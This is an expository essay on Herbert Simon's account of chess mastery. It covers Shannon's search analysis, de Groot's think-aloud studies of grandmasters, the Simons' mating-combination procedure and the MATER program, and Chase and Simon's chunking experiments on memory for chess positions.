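# Herbert Simon's theory of chess mastery as selective search

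## Chess as a search problem, and how de Groot studied masters' thinking

Chess masters sometimes play combinations, runs of forcing moves that often begin with a sacrifice and make sense only several moves later. Psychologists have long disagreed about how masters find them. In 1962 Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and his son Peter argued that masters find them by searching. Like other players, masters try out moves and replies in their heads, but they use rules of thumb to discard nearly every possibility without examining it, so they need neither a prodigious memory nor a flash of insight. Other researchers have held that masters recognise patterns they have learned, simply see the right move, or look further ahead than weaker players. Researchers can also test these explanations with chess programs, because a programmer can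 choose how much a program searches and how much chess knowledge it contains.

### The game tree

Each legal move in a chess position leads to a new position, where each of the opponent's replies leads to another, and so on. The game tree is the branching set of all positions that can follow from the present one. A ply is one move by one side, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies. Chess players usually count the pair as one move, so "three moves deep" means six plies. Base moves are the legal moves in the position on the board. The branching factor is the average number of moves considered at each position.

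A player who considered everything would have to examine every legal move at each turn. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot (1978) counted the legal moves in 350 positions, most of them diagrams from a collection of master games. The average is 20 on the first move, rises to about 40 around the seventeenth, and falls back to 20 late in a long game. Over whole games, the average is between 30 and 35.

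With 35 moves at every position, one move by each side already gives 1,225 lines of play. Three moves by each side give 35^6, or 1.8 billion. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, carried the sum to the end of the game. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, took about 30 legal moves per position, hence roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, and a game of 40 moves. That makes 10^120 lines. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need, Shannon wrote, over 10^90 years to choose its first move. (He was being generous. His figures actually give something like 10^106.)

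### Evaluation and minimax

Search, in chess, means looking ahead by generating moves and replies and judging the positions they lead to. Since nobody can search to the end of the game, a player or program has to stop somewhere and evaluate the position reached, which means judging it without looking further. Shannon offered a crude formula for this evaluation, f, which is White's total minus Black's. Each side gets 9 points for its queen, 5 for each rook, 3 for each bishop or knight and 1 for each pawn. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. A side loses half a point for each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White is a knight ahead, has one more doubled pawn than Black and has five more legal moves, f is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5, or 3.

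The minimax rule uses such numbers to choose a move. White tries to maximize f and Black to minimize it, and each assumes the other will play well. Here is a two-ply search with three base moves for White and three replies to each. The values in the last column come from Shannon's example, and the nine evaluations were invented to fit them.

| White's base move | Black's 1st reply | Black's 2nd reply | Black's 3rd reply | Value of the base move |
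|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +6 | +1 |
| B | +8 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | −6 | +3 | +9 | −6 |

Each base move is worth the lowest number in its row, because Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. White therefore picks the row whose lowest number is highest, which is A. C offers the highest single score, +9, but Black would choose the first reply and leave White with −6. A deeper search works the same way, starting from the last ply and going back to the current position, taking the minimum wherever Black chooses and the maximum wherever White does.

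### Safe and unsafe pruning

Some of that work was unnecessary. Suppose White has examined row A and knows that A is worth +1. In row B the second reply gives −7. White can skip the third reply, because Black can already hold B to −7 or less, so B cannot beat A. In row C the first reply is already no better for White than +1, so White can skip the other two. White chooses the same move after looking at six positions instead of nine.

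Skipping a branch of the tree is called pruning, and this kind, which programmers worked out in the years after Shannon's paper, is called alpha-beta pruning. The branches it skips provably cannot change the choice of move. How much work it saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If the best move always comes first, a six-ply search with 35 moves per position needs about 86,000 final positions instead of 1.8 billion, but if the worst always comes first, it saves nothing. Even the best case only cuts the effective branching factor to about six, the square root of 35, so the tree still grows exponentially, though the program can search about twice as deep with the same amount of work.

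A player who drops move C without examining any reply, because it looks bad, is pruning by heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually helps but is not guaranteed to. This can save far more search than alpha-beta does, but it can also discard the winning move. Shannon therefore warned against screening out moves merely because they look bad at first sight. His example was a move that leaves a piece where the opponent can capture it, as a sacrifice does. Such a move is often very strong when the capture turns out to be unsafe.

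What Shannon called a Type A program examines every legal move to a fixed depth, an approach also known as full-width or brute-force search. He thought it would be slow and weak. To look three moves ahead for each side, it would have to evaluate about a billion positions, which would take more than sixteen minutes per move at a microsecond per position. It would also stop at the fixed depth whatever the position. If the last move it examined were White capturing a queen in an exchange of queens, the formula would put White nine points ahead even though Black was about to recapture.

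A Type B program searches selectively. Shannon's design added a test for whether a position had settled down, with no piece hanging and no exchange half finished. The program would follow a line until the position was quiet (at least two moves, at most about ten) and only then evaluate it. The design also scored how far each move deserved exploring, with high scores for checks, captures and attacks and low scores for quiet moves. The required score would rise with depth, so the program would explore fewer moves at deeper positions. Selection greatly reduces the number of lines to search. A program that kept only three moves at each position would have 729 lines to examine after six plies and about half a million after twelve, but it would find the right move only if that move was among the three it kept.

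Shannon believed that good human players work in the Type B way, and he had some evidence. He described a chess master who examined 16 variations while choosing a move, the longest nine plies, and 44 positions in all. The record came from de Groot, who had published the original Dutch version of his book in 1946.

### The Elo scale

Chess players use the Elo rating, a numerical scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo, to define who counts as a master. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average, 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, which is 76 per cent for a lead of 200 and 91 per cent for a lead of 400. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) gives the usual bands: grandmasters are generally above 2500, International Masters between 2400 and 2500, masters between 2200 and 2400, experts between 2000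 and 2200, class A players between 1800 and 2000, class B players between 1600 and 1800, and so on down.

De Groot's players had no ratings because Elo's system did not yet exist. Elo later estimated the strength of past players from their results. He put de Groot's six grandmasters between 2560 and 2690 in their best five years, and four of de Groot's masters between 2440 and 2480.

### De Groot's experiment

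De Groot ran his sessions between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student at the University of Amsterdam and an active international player. He was able to test grandmasters because several of the world's best players came to the Netherlands for a tournament in the autumn of 1938, and because in 1939 he sailed with players bound for the team championship in Buenos Aires and ran experiments on board. The grandmasters were the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, along with Paul Keres, Reuben Fine, Salo Flohr and Savielly Tartakower. He also tested four Dutch masters (and served as a fifth himself), two women's champions of the Netherlands, five strong Amsterdam players whom he equated with American experts, and five weaker club players.

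Each player turned away while de Groot set up an unfamiliar position from a real game. The player then had to choose a move and play it on the board, as in a tournament, while saying aloud everything that came to mind, including mistakes and abandoned ideas. De Groot had no tape recorder, so he wrote it all down by hand. This kind of transcript is called a think-aloud protocol.

Most of the comparisons use one position, A, which de Groot gave to nineteen players. It came from a game he had played in 1936. White, to move, has 56 legal moves, one of which, capturing a knight on d5 with the bishop on a2, wins by force. If Black retakes with the other knight, he loses a piece, and if he retakes with the bishop, he loses a rook for a minor piece. He has to retake with a pawn, which shuts in his own bishop and leaves his remaining knight tied down. The full proof is long, but a grandmaster could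 see enough in a few plies to play the move. The capture was hard to find because good players are reluctant to swap a strong attacking bishop for a knight, and many of the weaker players never mentioned it.

De Groot recorded the minutes taken in each protocol, the number of different base moves, the number of times the player restarted a line, the total number of moves mentioned in the tree, and the length in plies of the longest line. Across all positions, the average player took about 15 minutes and considered only four or five base moves. Even in position A, the nineteen players together considered only 22 of the 56 legal moves.

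De Groot had expected the masters to do better and to calculate deeper, and they did do better. Gobet gives the averages for position A, scoring the chosen move from 0 (loses) to 5 (wins). He worked out the figures for masters and class players from the few usable protocols that de Groot printed.

| | Grandmasters (5) | Masters (2) | Experts (5) | Class players (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen move | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
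| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Positions visited | 35.0 | 93.0 | 30.8 | 43.0 |
| Longest line, in plies | 6.8 | 13.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Different base moves | 4.2 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

The most useful comparison is between the grandmasters and the experts, the only groups with more than two players. On position A the grandmasters visited 35 positions and the experts 31, and their longest lines differed by a fifth of a ply. The deepest line in either group was ten plies, reached by one grandmaster (Fine) and one expert. Gobet sums up the study by saying that grandmasters seldom look at more than 100 continuations before they move. That is a tiny fraction of the 1.8 billion lines in a six-ply tree, but the experts were just as selective. The grandmasters were somewhat quicker, but the main difference was in the moves the players chose. In de Groot's judgement, four of the five grandmasters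 would almost certainly have won the game, while all five experts missed the chance.

A finding of "no difference" from five players a side is weak evidence against a modest difference. Individuals varied enormously, with Alekhine mentioning 20 moves and Euwe 76. With that spread, a rough 95 per cent interval for the gap between the groups runs from 27 fewer positions for the grandmasters to 35 more, so grandmasters could easily search twice as much as experts without the study showing it. (Gobet has since repeated the study, as have Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) in *Expertise in Complex Decision Making*.) The results are much less consistent with the popular picture of a grandmaster who runs through thousands of positions while lesser players manage dozens.

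The method may also have hidden some of the grandmasters' search. Protocol counts include only what the player says, and most subjects felt that talking slowed their thinking. Euwe hardly minded, but Flohr found it very difficult and kept falling silent. Grandmasters also did not work as hard as they would have in a tournament, and de Groot thought they either would not or could not concentrate fully for more than five or ten minutes. Some of the weaker amateurs, by contrast, treated the session as an examination. All this would tend to make a real difference in search look smaller. It could hardly explain why the grandmasters chose better moves, since they were the less motivated group.

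### The "weaker players" were not novices

The five experts in the table were strong players. They included the winners of the Amsterdam chess federation's 1935, 1938 and 1939 championships, and on today's scale they would be rated around 2000 to 2200, higher than the great majority of tournament players. Grandmasters such as Alekhine were still much stronger. Based on the grandmasters' peak ratings, the gap was perhaps 450 to 650 points, and under the Elo formula a player with that large a lead is expected to score at least 93 points in every hundred games.

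Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Expert and "Novice" Problem Solving Strategies in Chess*, reviewed sixty years of citations and found that authors frequently credit de Groot with showing that experts and novices search alike. He actually compared grandmasters with what Bilalić and colleagues call candidate masters. The mistake is easy to make because William Chase and Herbert Simon's influential 1973 summary, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, refers only to masters and "weaker players", and a reader who has never seen the list of subjects will assume the weaker players were beginners. The chess publisher ChessBase says that de Groot tested everyone from "rank beginners" upwards. His weakest subjects were in fact regular club players, down to about class C, and he did not include them in his detailed comparison with the grandmasters.

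De Groot's data compare only very good players with the best in the world. Players could therefore search more and more as they improve from beginner to expert, and then level off. The misquotation rules this out, because if novices searched as widely and as deeply as grandmasters, learning to search could play no part in becoming good at chess.

Several plies were enough to see the point of the bishop capture, and the experts calculated that far on other moves, so shallow search does not explain why they missed it. De Groot attributed the grandmasters' advantage to experience, which told them at once where to look. He went on to test the idea by showing players a position for a few seconds and asking them to reconstruct it. But the word "experience" explains little about what makes grandmasters better than experts if they do not search more.

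## Simon's 1962 argument that masters find combinations by selective search

De Groot attributed the grandmasters' better moves to experience but left open what experience allows a player to do. In October 1962, Herbert and Peter Simon proposed an answer for one kind of move, the start of a mating combination (one that ends in checkmate). They began their five-page paper, *Trial and error search in solving difficult problems* (Simon and Simon, 1962), with the awe grandmasters inspire. People who have trouble remembering their own telephone numbers take them for prodigies, and psychologists could not fit what they do into theories of problem solving. The Simons wanted to clear away what they called mythology, and argued that success in chess depends on selective search "rather than on prodigies of memory and insight".

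The Simons denied that a player who searches for a combination must search nearly every line. Prodigious memory and prodigious insight are therefore not the only possible explanations of how a player can give up a queen now and deliver mate seven moves later. With about 30 legal moves in each position, a combination of eight moves by White and seven by Black is one of 30^15, or about 10^22, lines in the tree. A player with a prodigious memory might hold a usefully large part of that tree in mind, while one with prodigious insight would know the move without searching.

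### The procedure

The Simons' procedure looks only for checkmate. In outline, with White attacking, it runs as follows:

1. List White's forceful moves. In the strictest version these are the checks, moves that attack the enemy king and that Black must answer at once.
2. Count Black's legal replies to each, and try the move that leaves the fewest.
3. Take every one of those replies in turn, and start again from step 1 in the position it leads to.
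4. If a check leaves no legal reply, that line ends in mate. If White runs out of checks without mating, go back to the last choice and try the next move on the list.

The search stops once White has a mate against every reply Black can make along the way. The "trial and error" in the paper's title refers to going back and trying again.

The procedure uses heuristics to choose which of White's moves to examine, but it examines every legal reply by Black. White needs only one good move at each turn, so skipping some of White's moves can at worst cause the procedure to miss a mate. Skipping even one of Black's replies could hide an escape, and White might then sacrifice a queen for a mate that isn't there. Any mate the procedure finds is therefore real, but a mate may still exist when it finds none.

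Step 2 is the important heuristic. Checkmate is a check with zero legal replies, so the number of replies is a rough measure of how near White is to mate. In *An Example of Human Chess Play in the Light of Chess Playing* (Newell and Simon, 1964), Simon and his long-standing collaborator, the computer scientist Allen Newell, traced the rule to the idea that mate is possible only if the opponent has very little choice, so the attacker should look first where the opponent has least. They attributed most of the procedure's power to this rule and noted a useful side effect: the tree hardly widens as it gets deeper.

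To prove a mate in eight, White must have an answer to every possible sequence of seven replies. If Black had 30 replies at each turn, the proof would contain 30^7 lines, or about 22 billion, even if White guessed the right move every time. With four replies at each turn there would be 16,384 lines, with two there would be 128, and with one there would be a single line, however deep it went. Following a single line takes care and patience but not an exceptional memory, because the player only has to keep track of the current position and what to try next if the line fails.

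### Lasker against Thomas

Newell and Simon illustrated the procedure with one of the most famous mates in chess, which Edward Lasker played against George Thomas, the champion of the City of London Chess Club. The chess historian Edward Winter, in *Chaos in a Miniature*, dates the game to 29 October 1912.

After ten moves White's queen stands on h5, attacking the pawn on h7 beside Black's king on g8. White has knights on e4 and e5, and a bishop on d3 that would also attack h7 if the e4 knight moved. In the moves below, K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, pawns have no letter, x marks a capture and + marks a check. The third column gives the number of legal replies to each check. The last column gives the most restrictive alternative and the number of legal replies to it.

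| Move | White plays | Replies left | Black plays | Best rival check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Qxh7+ | 1 | Kxh7 | Qf7+ (3) |
| 12 | Nxf6+ | 2 | Kh6 | Ng5+ (3) |
| 13 | Neg4+ | 1 | Kg5 | Nf7+ (2) |
| 14 | h4+ | 1 | Kf4 | f4+ (2) |
| 15 | g3+ | 1 | Kf3 | Nh5+ (1) |
| 16 | Be2+ | 1 | Kg2 | Nh2+ or Ne5+ (1) |
| 17 | Rh2+ | 1 | Kg1 | Ne3+ (1) |
| 18 | Kd2 mate | 0 | | castling also mates |

White has three checks on move 11. The knight's capture on f6 leaves Black four replies, the queen's move to f7 leaves three, and the queen's capture on h7 leaves one, because Black has to take the queen. So the fewest-replies rule puts the queen sacrifice first. A player who screened out moves that lose material would have rejected the sacrifice, which is the mistake Shannon had warned about.

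On move 12 the knight leaves e4 with check and uncovers a second check from the bishop. Black cannot block or capture two attackers at once, so the king must move to h6 or h8. This is Black's only real choice, and h8 allows immediate mate by the other knight on g6, according to GameKnot's *Lasker-Thomas, London 1912*. After the king goes to h6, each check leaves exactly one legal reply, and the king is forced down the board to g1, where White mates by moving his own king out of the way of a rook.

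The mate takes eight moves by White and seven by Black, or 15 plies. Proving it requires those 15 branches plus two more for the alternative at move 12, for a total of 17. Newell and Simon report that the procedure examined 52 branches to find the mate, so about 35 must have followed checks that led nowhere, a negligible number compared with 10^22 lines.

A tree with 52 branches in 15 plies has an effective branching factor of about 1.14, compared with 30 for the full tree. This factor is the width b of an even tree with the same number of branches and plies, found by solving b + b^2 + … + b^15 = 52. Restricting White to checks accounts for part of the reduction. White has between three and seven checks in each of the first six positions of the game line, and with, say, four checks a turn and one reply to each, there would still be 4^8, or about 65,000, lines. The rest of the reduction comes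 from trying the most restrictive check first and stopping at the first mate.

A search that stops at the first mate it finds can miss a faster one. Lasker could have mated a move sooner. Alekhine went over the game in Moscow with another master, Ossip Bernstein, and then told Lasker that on move 16 White could play Kf1 or castle, after which Black cannot stop a knight from mating on h2. Neither move gives check, so a search restricted to checks would never generate them. A chess club in Australia wrote to point out another quick mate, starting with 14 f4+. This one consists entirely of checks, but 14 f4+ leaves Black two replies and 14 h4+ leaves only one, so a search using the fewest-replies rule tries the slower mate first and stops when it succeeds.

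Lasker made the same choice. He later recalled that he had only about a minute to spare at that point. One decision in one game doesn't show that he was following the fewest-replies rule, and pushing the h-pawn would also appeal to a player short of time because it leaves less to check.

### MATER

Newell and Simon present the 52 branches as the output of a computer program, but the 1962 version seems to have run on paper. As Chess Programming Wiki's *Mater* recounts, the Simons worked the procedure through by hand. The test set was the 129 positions in the chapter on mating attacks in *The Middlegame in Chess*, a textbook by Reuben Fine, who had been one of de Groot's grandmasters. The procedure found the mate in 52 of them, or 40 per cent. (That this is also the number of branches in the Lasker example is a coincidence.)

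George Baylor, a student of Simon's, then turned the procedure into a working program called MATER. In *A Chess Mating Combinations Program*, Baylor and Simon (1966) stressed that MATER does not play chess. Given a position with tactical possibilities, it looks for a forced mate.

The first version, MATER I, generates only checks. It drops any check that leaves more than four legal replies and tries the rest starting with those that leave the fewest. It breaks ties in favor of double checks, and then checks that Black cannot answer with a capture. For the defender, it examines captures first, then king moves, then moves that block the check, in order to find any reply that ruins the attack quickly. Once it finds one, it abandons that check. With these tie-breaks, the program's ordering would match Lasker's choice at every move up to the seventeenth except the sixteenth, where three checks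 are tied.

MATER I also has a stopping rule. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it continues along a line only while the number of Black's possible replies keeps falling. From the maximum of four replies, the longest possible sequence is four, three, two, one, none, which takes nine plies (five moves by White and four by Black). Taken literally, this rule would have prevented MATER I from finding Lasker's mate, where the number of replies rises from one to two on the second move and then stays at one for five moves in a row. Either the wiki states the rule more strictly than the program applied it, or the program could not find some mates that the hand procedure could.

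One of the test positions is the end of the "Immortal Game", which Adolf Anderssen won in 1851 by sacrificing his queen to mate on the next move. The queen sacrifice leaves Black two replies, but two bishop checks leave only one each. The fewest-replies rule therefore ranks both checks ahead of the winning move, and the program has to try and reject them before it tries the sacrifice. The rule can put moves in the wrong order like this without making the program miss the mate, though the program then has to examine a few extra positions.

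MATER I cannot find the win in another of Fine's positions because the key move does not give check. White's queen is on h6, next to Black's cornered king, and under attack from Black's queen. White wins by ignoring the attack and playing a knight to g5. This threatens mate on h7, and if Black takes the queen, the knight mates on f7.

Baylor and Simon dealt with such cases in MATER II (1964), a version that tries checks first. If they fail, it uses information from the near misses, the lines in which Black survived with a single legal reply. It then considers quiet moves that bring more force to bear on the squares around the enemy king. To test one, the program makes the move, lets Black pass, and looks for a mate in one. If it finds one, the quiet move threatens mate, and the program searches Black's defences. According to the wiki, the exploratory checks resemble what de Groot called a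 sample variation, a line that a player tries early, mainly to gather information.

But MATER II generates such threats only for White's first move, so it would still miss Alekhine's improvement to Lasker's game, a quiet king move on the sixth move of the combination.

To find the hardest mates in the tests, the program examined about 100 positions and took three minutes on an IBM 7090, a large mainframe of the day. That is nearly two seconds per position, whereas Shannon had imagined a microsecond, but this speed was enough because the program searched so few positions. It was slow partly because Baylor and Simon wrote it in IPL, a language for handling lists of symbols, and did not try to speed up basic board operations.

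Dennis Cooper and Ed Kozdrowicki later built a version of MATER into their own chess program. Monroe Newborn, who wrote an early history of computer chess, thought MATER interesting in its own right but found that it did not measurably strengthen their program. He observed that forcing mate is a fairly small part of playing chess.

### Sufficient and actual mechanisms

The Simons had shown that a procedure within ordinary human powers can find a mate eight moves deep. Selective search is therefore a sufficient mechanism, meaning that it would produce the behaviour if players used it. Their result does not show that players do use it, since quite different processes can lead to the same move.

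In 1942 *Chess Review* published a game in which K. S. Kibbey reached almost the same position as Lasker, sacrificed his queen on h7 and mated in seven moves, using the quicker line that Lasker had missed. Fred Reinfeld, who presented the game, remarked that there is nothing new under the sun. Lasker's game had been in print for thirty years, so we can't tell from the moves alone whether Kibbey worked out the sacrifice at the board or played it from memory with hardly any search.

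We do not know how much Lasker searched. A German magazine reported that he announced mate in seven before giving up the queen, and a 1913 book gave it as mate in eight. If he did announce a mate, he had presumably seen the whole line. But he recalled having about a minute left on move 14, which is also consistent with him sacrificing the queen because the attack looked irresistible and then finding the checks one at a time.

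Still, the sufficiency result is worth having, because the case for prodigies depends on an impossibility. It says that ordinary search could not find these combinations, so masters must have extraordinary powers. One worked example is enough to break that inference, and the Simons had 52. (It would not follow that no master has an extraordinary memory, only that the combinations are no evidence for it.)

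The argument is much weaker as a theory of how masters play. The procedure missed 60 per cent of the positions in Fine's chapter. Fine chose them to teach mating attacks, so they should have suited the procedure as well as any positions could. If masters can solve most of them, as seems likely, they must be doing something the Simons left out. MATER II shows that quiet threats account for some of it.

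The positions also came with a hint that there was a mate to find. SparkChess' *Edward Lasker vs. George Alan Thomas* presents the game as a puzzle in which White can win in seven. Fine's readers knew from the chapter title what to look for, and MATER in effect had the same hint because it searches only for mates. Lasker had no such hint. In a game, a player must first suspect that there is a mate to find, and the procedure does not explain that suspicion.

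In its defence, the search examines so few positions that a player could run it every turn out of habit, giving up when the checks run out. Good players are often told to look at every check. This would work fairly well for short mates, but on nearly every turn there is no mate, and the player would still have to choose a move.

On those turns the procedure helps very little, because it relies on two features of checkmate that other goals, such as a better pawn structure or a safer king, lack. Checkmate is unmistakable, so the search can stop there without evaluating anything. And the number of replies, which is simple to count, tends to fall as mate gets closer.

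MATER would never have considered the winning bishop capture in de Groot's position A, because the capture gives no check and leads to no mate. This is one of the few positions in which anyone had measured what separates the best players from very good ones, and the 1962 procedure cannot explain the difference.

### Simon's comparison with players

Simon knew that a program's success does not make it a theory of human thinking. He wrote programs to solve problems people find hard, leaving out processes no human could carry out, and then compared each program's steps with what people said while solving the same problem. Where the two differed, he changed the program.

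In the early 1960s, Simon could compare programs with human players mostly by how many positions they searched. Newell and Simon found no evidence in de Groot's work of a player considering more than a hundred positions before a move, and did not believe that counting unspoken positions would more than double that figure. A program that searches tens of thousands of positions is therefore almost certainly doing something different from a human player. Newell and Simon reported that chess programs of the time searched from about 50 to about 800,000 positions. The mating procedure's searches were close to human size, with 52 branches for Lasker's combination and about 100 positions for MATER's hardest mates.

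Simon meant his programs as psychology in that sense. The IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* groups MATER with the complete chess program that he, Newell and Cliff Shaw had described in 1958, and says both model "highly selective humanoid search". It contrasts them with later, much stronger machines that made up for a lack of chess knowledge with computing power.

The match in size is good evidence against full-width search in humans but poor evidence for the fewest-replies rule. Any theory in which players examine few positions predicts a small number, including the theory that they recognise the right move and check it briefly. The two sets of numbers also come from different tasks. De Groot's players were choosing a move in positions such as A, which had no forced mate, while MATER was looking for mates. A sharper test would give the players and MATER the same mating positions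 and compare the order in which they try the moves. If players use the rule, they should mention the most restrictive check first, even when it is wrong, as in the Immortal Game, and they should find 14 h4+ more often than the faster 14 f4+.

Newell and Simon acknowledged other mismatches between chess programs and human players. Human players repeatedly return to the same base move, each time looking further ahead or along a new branch, which de Groot called progressive deepening. They also stop to restate the problem. Chess programs did little of the first and none of the second. Newell and Simon examined one player's think-aloud protocol to learn more about such habits, and described this work as only the first stage of building a program that would match his behaviour in detail.

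Newell and Simon also reported a finding that the search theory did not explain. De Groot's measures of search had not distinguished strong players from weak ones, but his reconstruction test did. Grandmasters could rebuild a position perfectly from memory, while weaker players did markedly worse. Newell and Simon called perception a "possibly important aspect of human play" but did not pursue it, because their protocol contained no direct evidence about it. Within ten years Simon was studying perception and estimating that a master knows about 50,000 patterns.

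## The view that mastery rests on recognising learned patterns

In de Groot's reconstruction test, Euwe looked for a few seconds at the 22-piece position in *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) and then placed every piece correctly from memory. De Groot placed 21 correctly, an expert 16 and an average player 9.

Nobody can search far in a few seconds, so strong players must get something from the board before they start to calculate. Gobet recounts in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that De Groot thought Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. But another, simpler explanation for the scores is that grandmasters have unusually good memories. This would have been a problem for Simon, who had argued in 1962 that masters do not need them.

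### Chase and Simon's three players

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a master (Hans Berliner), a class A player and a beginner. They took middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces and endgame positions with 12 to 15 from published games, and made random positions by scattering the pieces from real positions over the board.

In the memory task, the player looked at a position for five seconds and rebuilt it on an empty board, and got more five-second looks if the first attempt was not perfect. In the copying task, the position stayed in view beside the empty board, and the player could glance at it as often as he liked. Chase and Simon videotaped both tasks and timed the placement of each piece to a tenth of a second.

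These are the average results after the first five-second look:

| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game: pieces correct | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgame: pieces correct | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random middle game: pieces correct | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Middle game: pieces per chunk | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Middle game: number of chunks | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) read the random-board figures off Chase and Simon's graph.

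Berliner placed 16 pieces correctly, well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's masters and grandmasters typically managed. Chase and Simon blamed the positions, some of which came from weaker players' games or from the middle of an exchange, and Berliner complained that some looked "unreasonable". On nine quieter positions from a book of puzzles, he got 81 per cent of the pieces right, the class A player 49 per cent and the beginner 33 per cent. Berliner recognised four of the nine games, but he did only slightly better on those (83 per cent) than on the rest (79 per cent), so his advantage came from something smaller than the memory of a whole game.

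### Random boards

A player with a better memory in general should remember more pieces wherever they stand. Berliner remembered four times as many as the beginner on real middle-game boards and no more than the beginner on random ones. His advantage therefore depended on the arrangement of the pieces, and he could only have learned which arrangements are common by playing and studying chess. His later looks at the real boards fit this too. After the first look he added about four pieces each time, while the others added five or six. (They also had more pieces left to add.)

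Chase and Simon's finding that skill gave no advantage in recalling random positions came from one master and four random boards, two of them middle games. Gobet and Simon reviewed 13 experiments with random positions and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 600 tries. The advantage is small, at roughly one extra piece per 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect it individually. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, also found an effect of skill on randomised positions, with 36 players, and the meta-analysis *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* extends the finding beyond chess.

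Gobet and Simon's explanation is that even a random board contains a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and a master knows more groups. They rejected the idea that masters guess more, because in one of their experiments the masters put fewer pieces on wrong squares (2.4 per board) than the experts (5.5) or the class A players (3.9).

The general-memory theory could still explain the small advantage if masters could hold one more item in mind than other people. The extra item would be one piece on a random board but could be a group of four or five on a real board, which would roughly fit the data. Two findings count against this explanation. In 1927 three Soviet psychologists, Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik, gave top masters a battery of tests, and the masters did better than non-players only when the material involved chess. And when Gobet and Simon simulated the recall test on a computer,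 the program improved on random boards as it learned more patterns from grandmaster games, although nothing else about its memory changed.

### How Chase and Simon found the chunks

People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, which stores what they currently have in mind. To remember 20 pieces, a master must group several into each item. Chase and Simon used the term "chunk" for a familiar group of pieces that a player recognises and remembers as one unit. On their account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the label leads to the pieces in long-term memory, the large and lasting store of what a person has learned.

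Chase and Simon used the copying task to work out how to tell where one chunk ended and the next began. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance, while pauses that included a new glance averaged about three seconds. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance, so they treated any pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as a boundary between chunks.

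Chase and Simon tested whether players recall positions in chunks by looking at how successively placed pieces were related: whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a color or a type. If so, pieces placed in quick succession should be closely related, and pieces separated by a long pause should be more like random pairs. In the memory task, pairs with none of these relations made up 3 per cent of the quick placements and 26 per cent of the slow ones, compared with 32 per cent of all possible pairs. Adjacent pawns of one color, one defending the other, made up 18 per cent of the quick placements but under 3 per cent of the slow ones.

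More than three quarters of Berliner's chunks were of three stereotyped kinds: pawn chains, castled kings with the pieces around them, and clusters of pieces of one color.

The results only partly fit the theory. Chase and Simon had expected a master to recall bigger chunks than weaker players, but no more of them. In the middle games, Berliner's chunks were about a fifth bigger than the class A player's, and he recalled about a third more of them, so the number of chunks contributed more to his advantage than their size. Chase and Simon suggested that he might group chunks into larger structures, or that he might infer where some pieces were from where they usually stand. The second suggestion is quite plausible, because de Groot had calculated that a player could place more than 44 per cent of the pieces correctly just by setting up an average master position.

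Experiments using other methods also support the existence of chunks. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, describe one by Peter Frey and Peter Adesman, who built up a position over six slides. Each slide was shown for two seconds and usually added four pieces. When the added pieces formed a chunk, players remembered the position better than when they saw the whole position for twelve seconds. In another experiment, Michelene Chi asked players to draw lines around the groups they saw on a diagram. When the players rebuilt the position, they took about 1.5 seconds between pieces in the same group and about 3 seconds when they crossed a line.

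### The estimate of 50,000 chunks

Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated the size of a master's vocabulary with a program called MAPP, which simulated the recall test. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, MAPP picks out a conspicuous piece and tries to recognise the pieces around it as a chunk, using a branching series of tests called a discrimination net. If it recognises a chunk, it puts the chunk's label in short-term memory. It then moves on to another piece, stopping when it has seven labels or runs out of conspicuous pieces. Finally, it decodes the labels to rebuild the position.

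MAPP matched the percentage of pieces that a class A player recalled. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results and estimated that a master would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Later writers usually give the figure as 50,000.

An extrapolation like this can't be precise. In a later simulation, reported in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (1996), Gobet and Simon found that recall rises with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each doubling of the vocabulary adds about the same number of percentage points. A small error in a master's recall score therefore produces a large error in the estimated number of chunks. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (2011), Chassy and Gobet list published estimates from 10,000 to 300,000 and note that all are indirect.

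The psychologist Dennis Holding, who favored a theory based on search, argued that 2,500 chunks might be enough. A king behind three pawns looks much the same for White and Black, and on either side of the board, so one chunk could cover all these cases if it recorded only how the pieces relate to each other.

Gobet and Simon tested whether chunks record location by showing 25 players real positions and mirror images of them. A left-right reflection keeps every attack and defence but moves the pieces to different squares. If chunks did not record location, players should have recalled the reflected positions just as well. Masters' recall fell from 77 per cent to 63, experts' from 50 to 39 and class A players' from 35 to 28. The average loss was 10.3 percentage points, close to the 11.4 in a simulation whose chunks all recorded exact squares.

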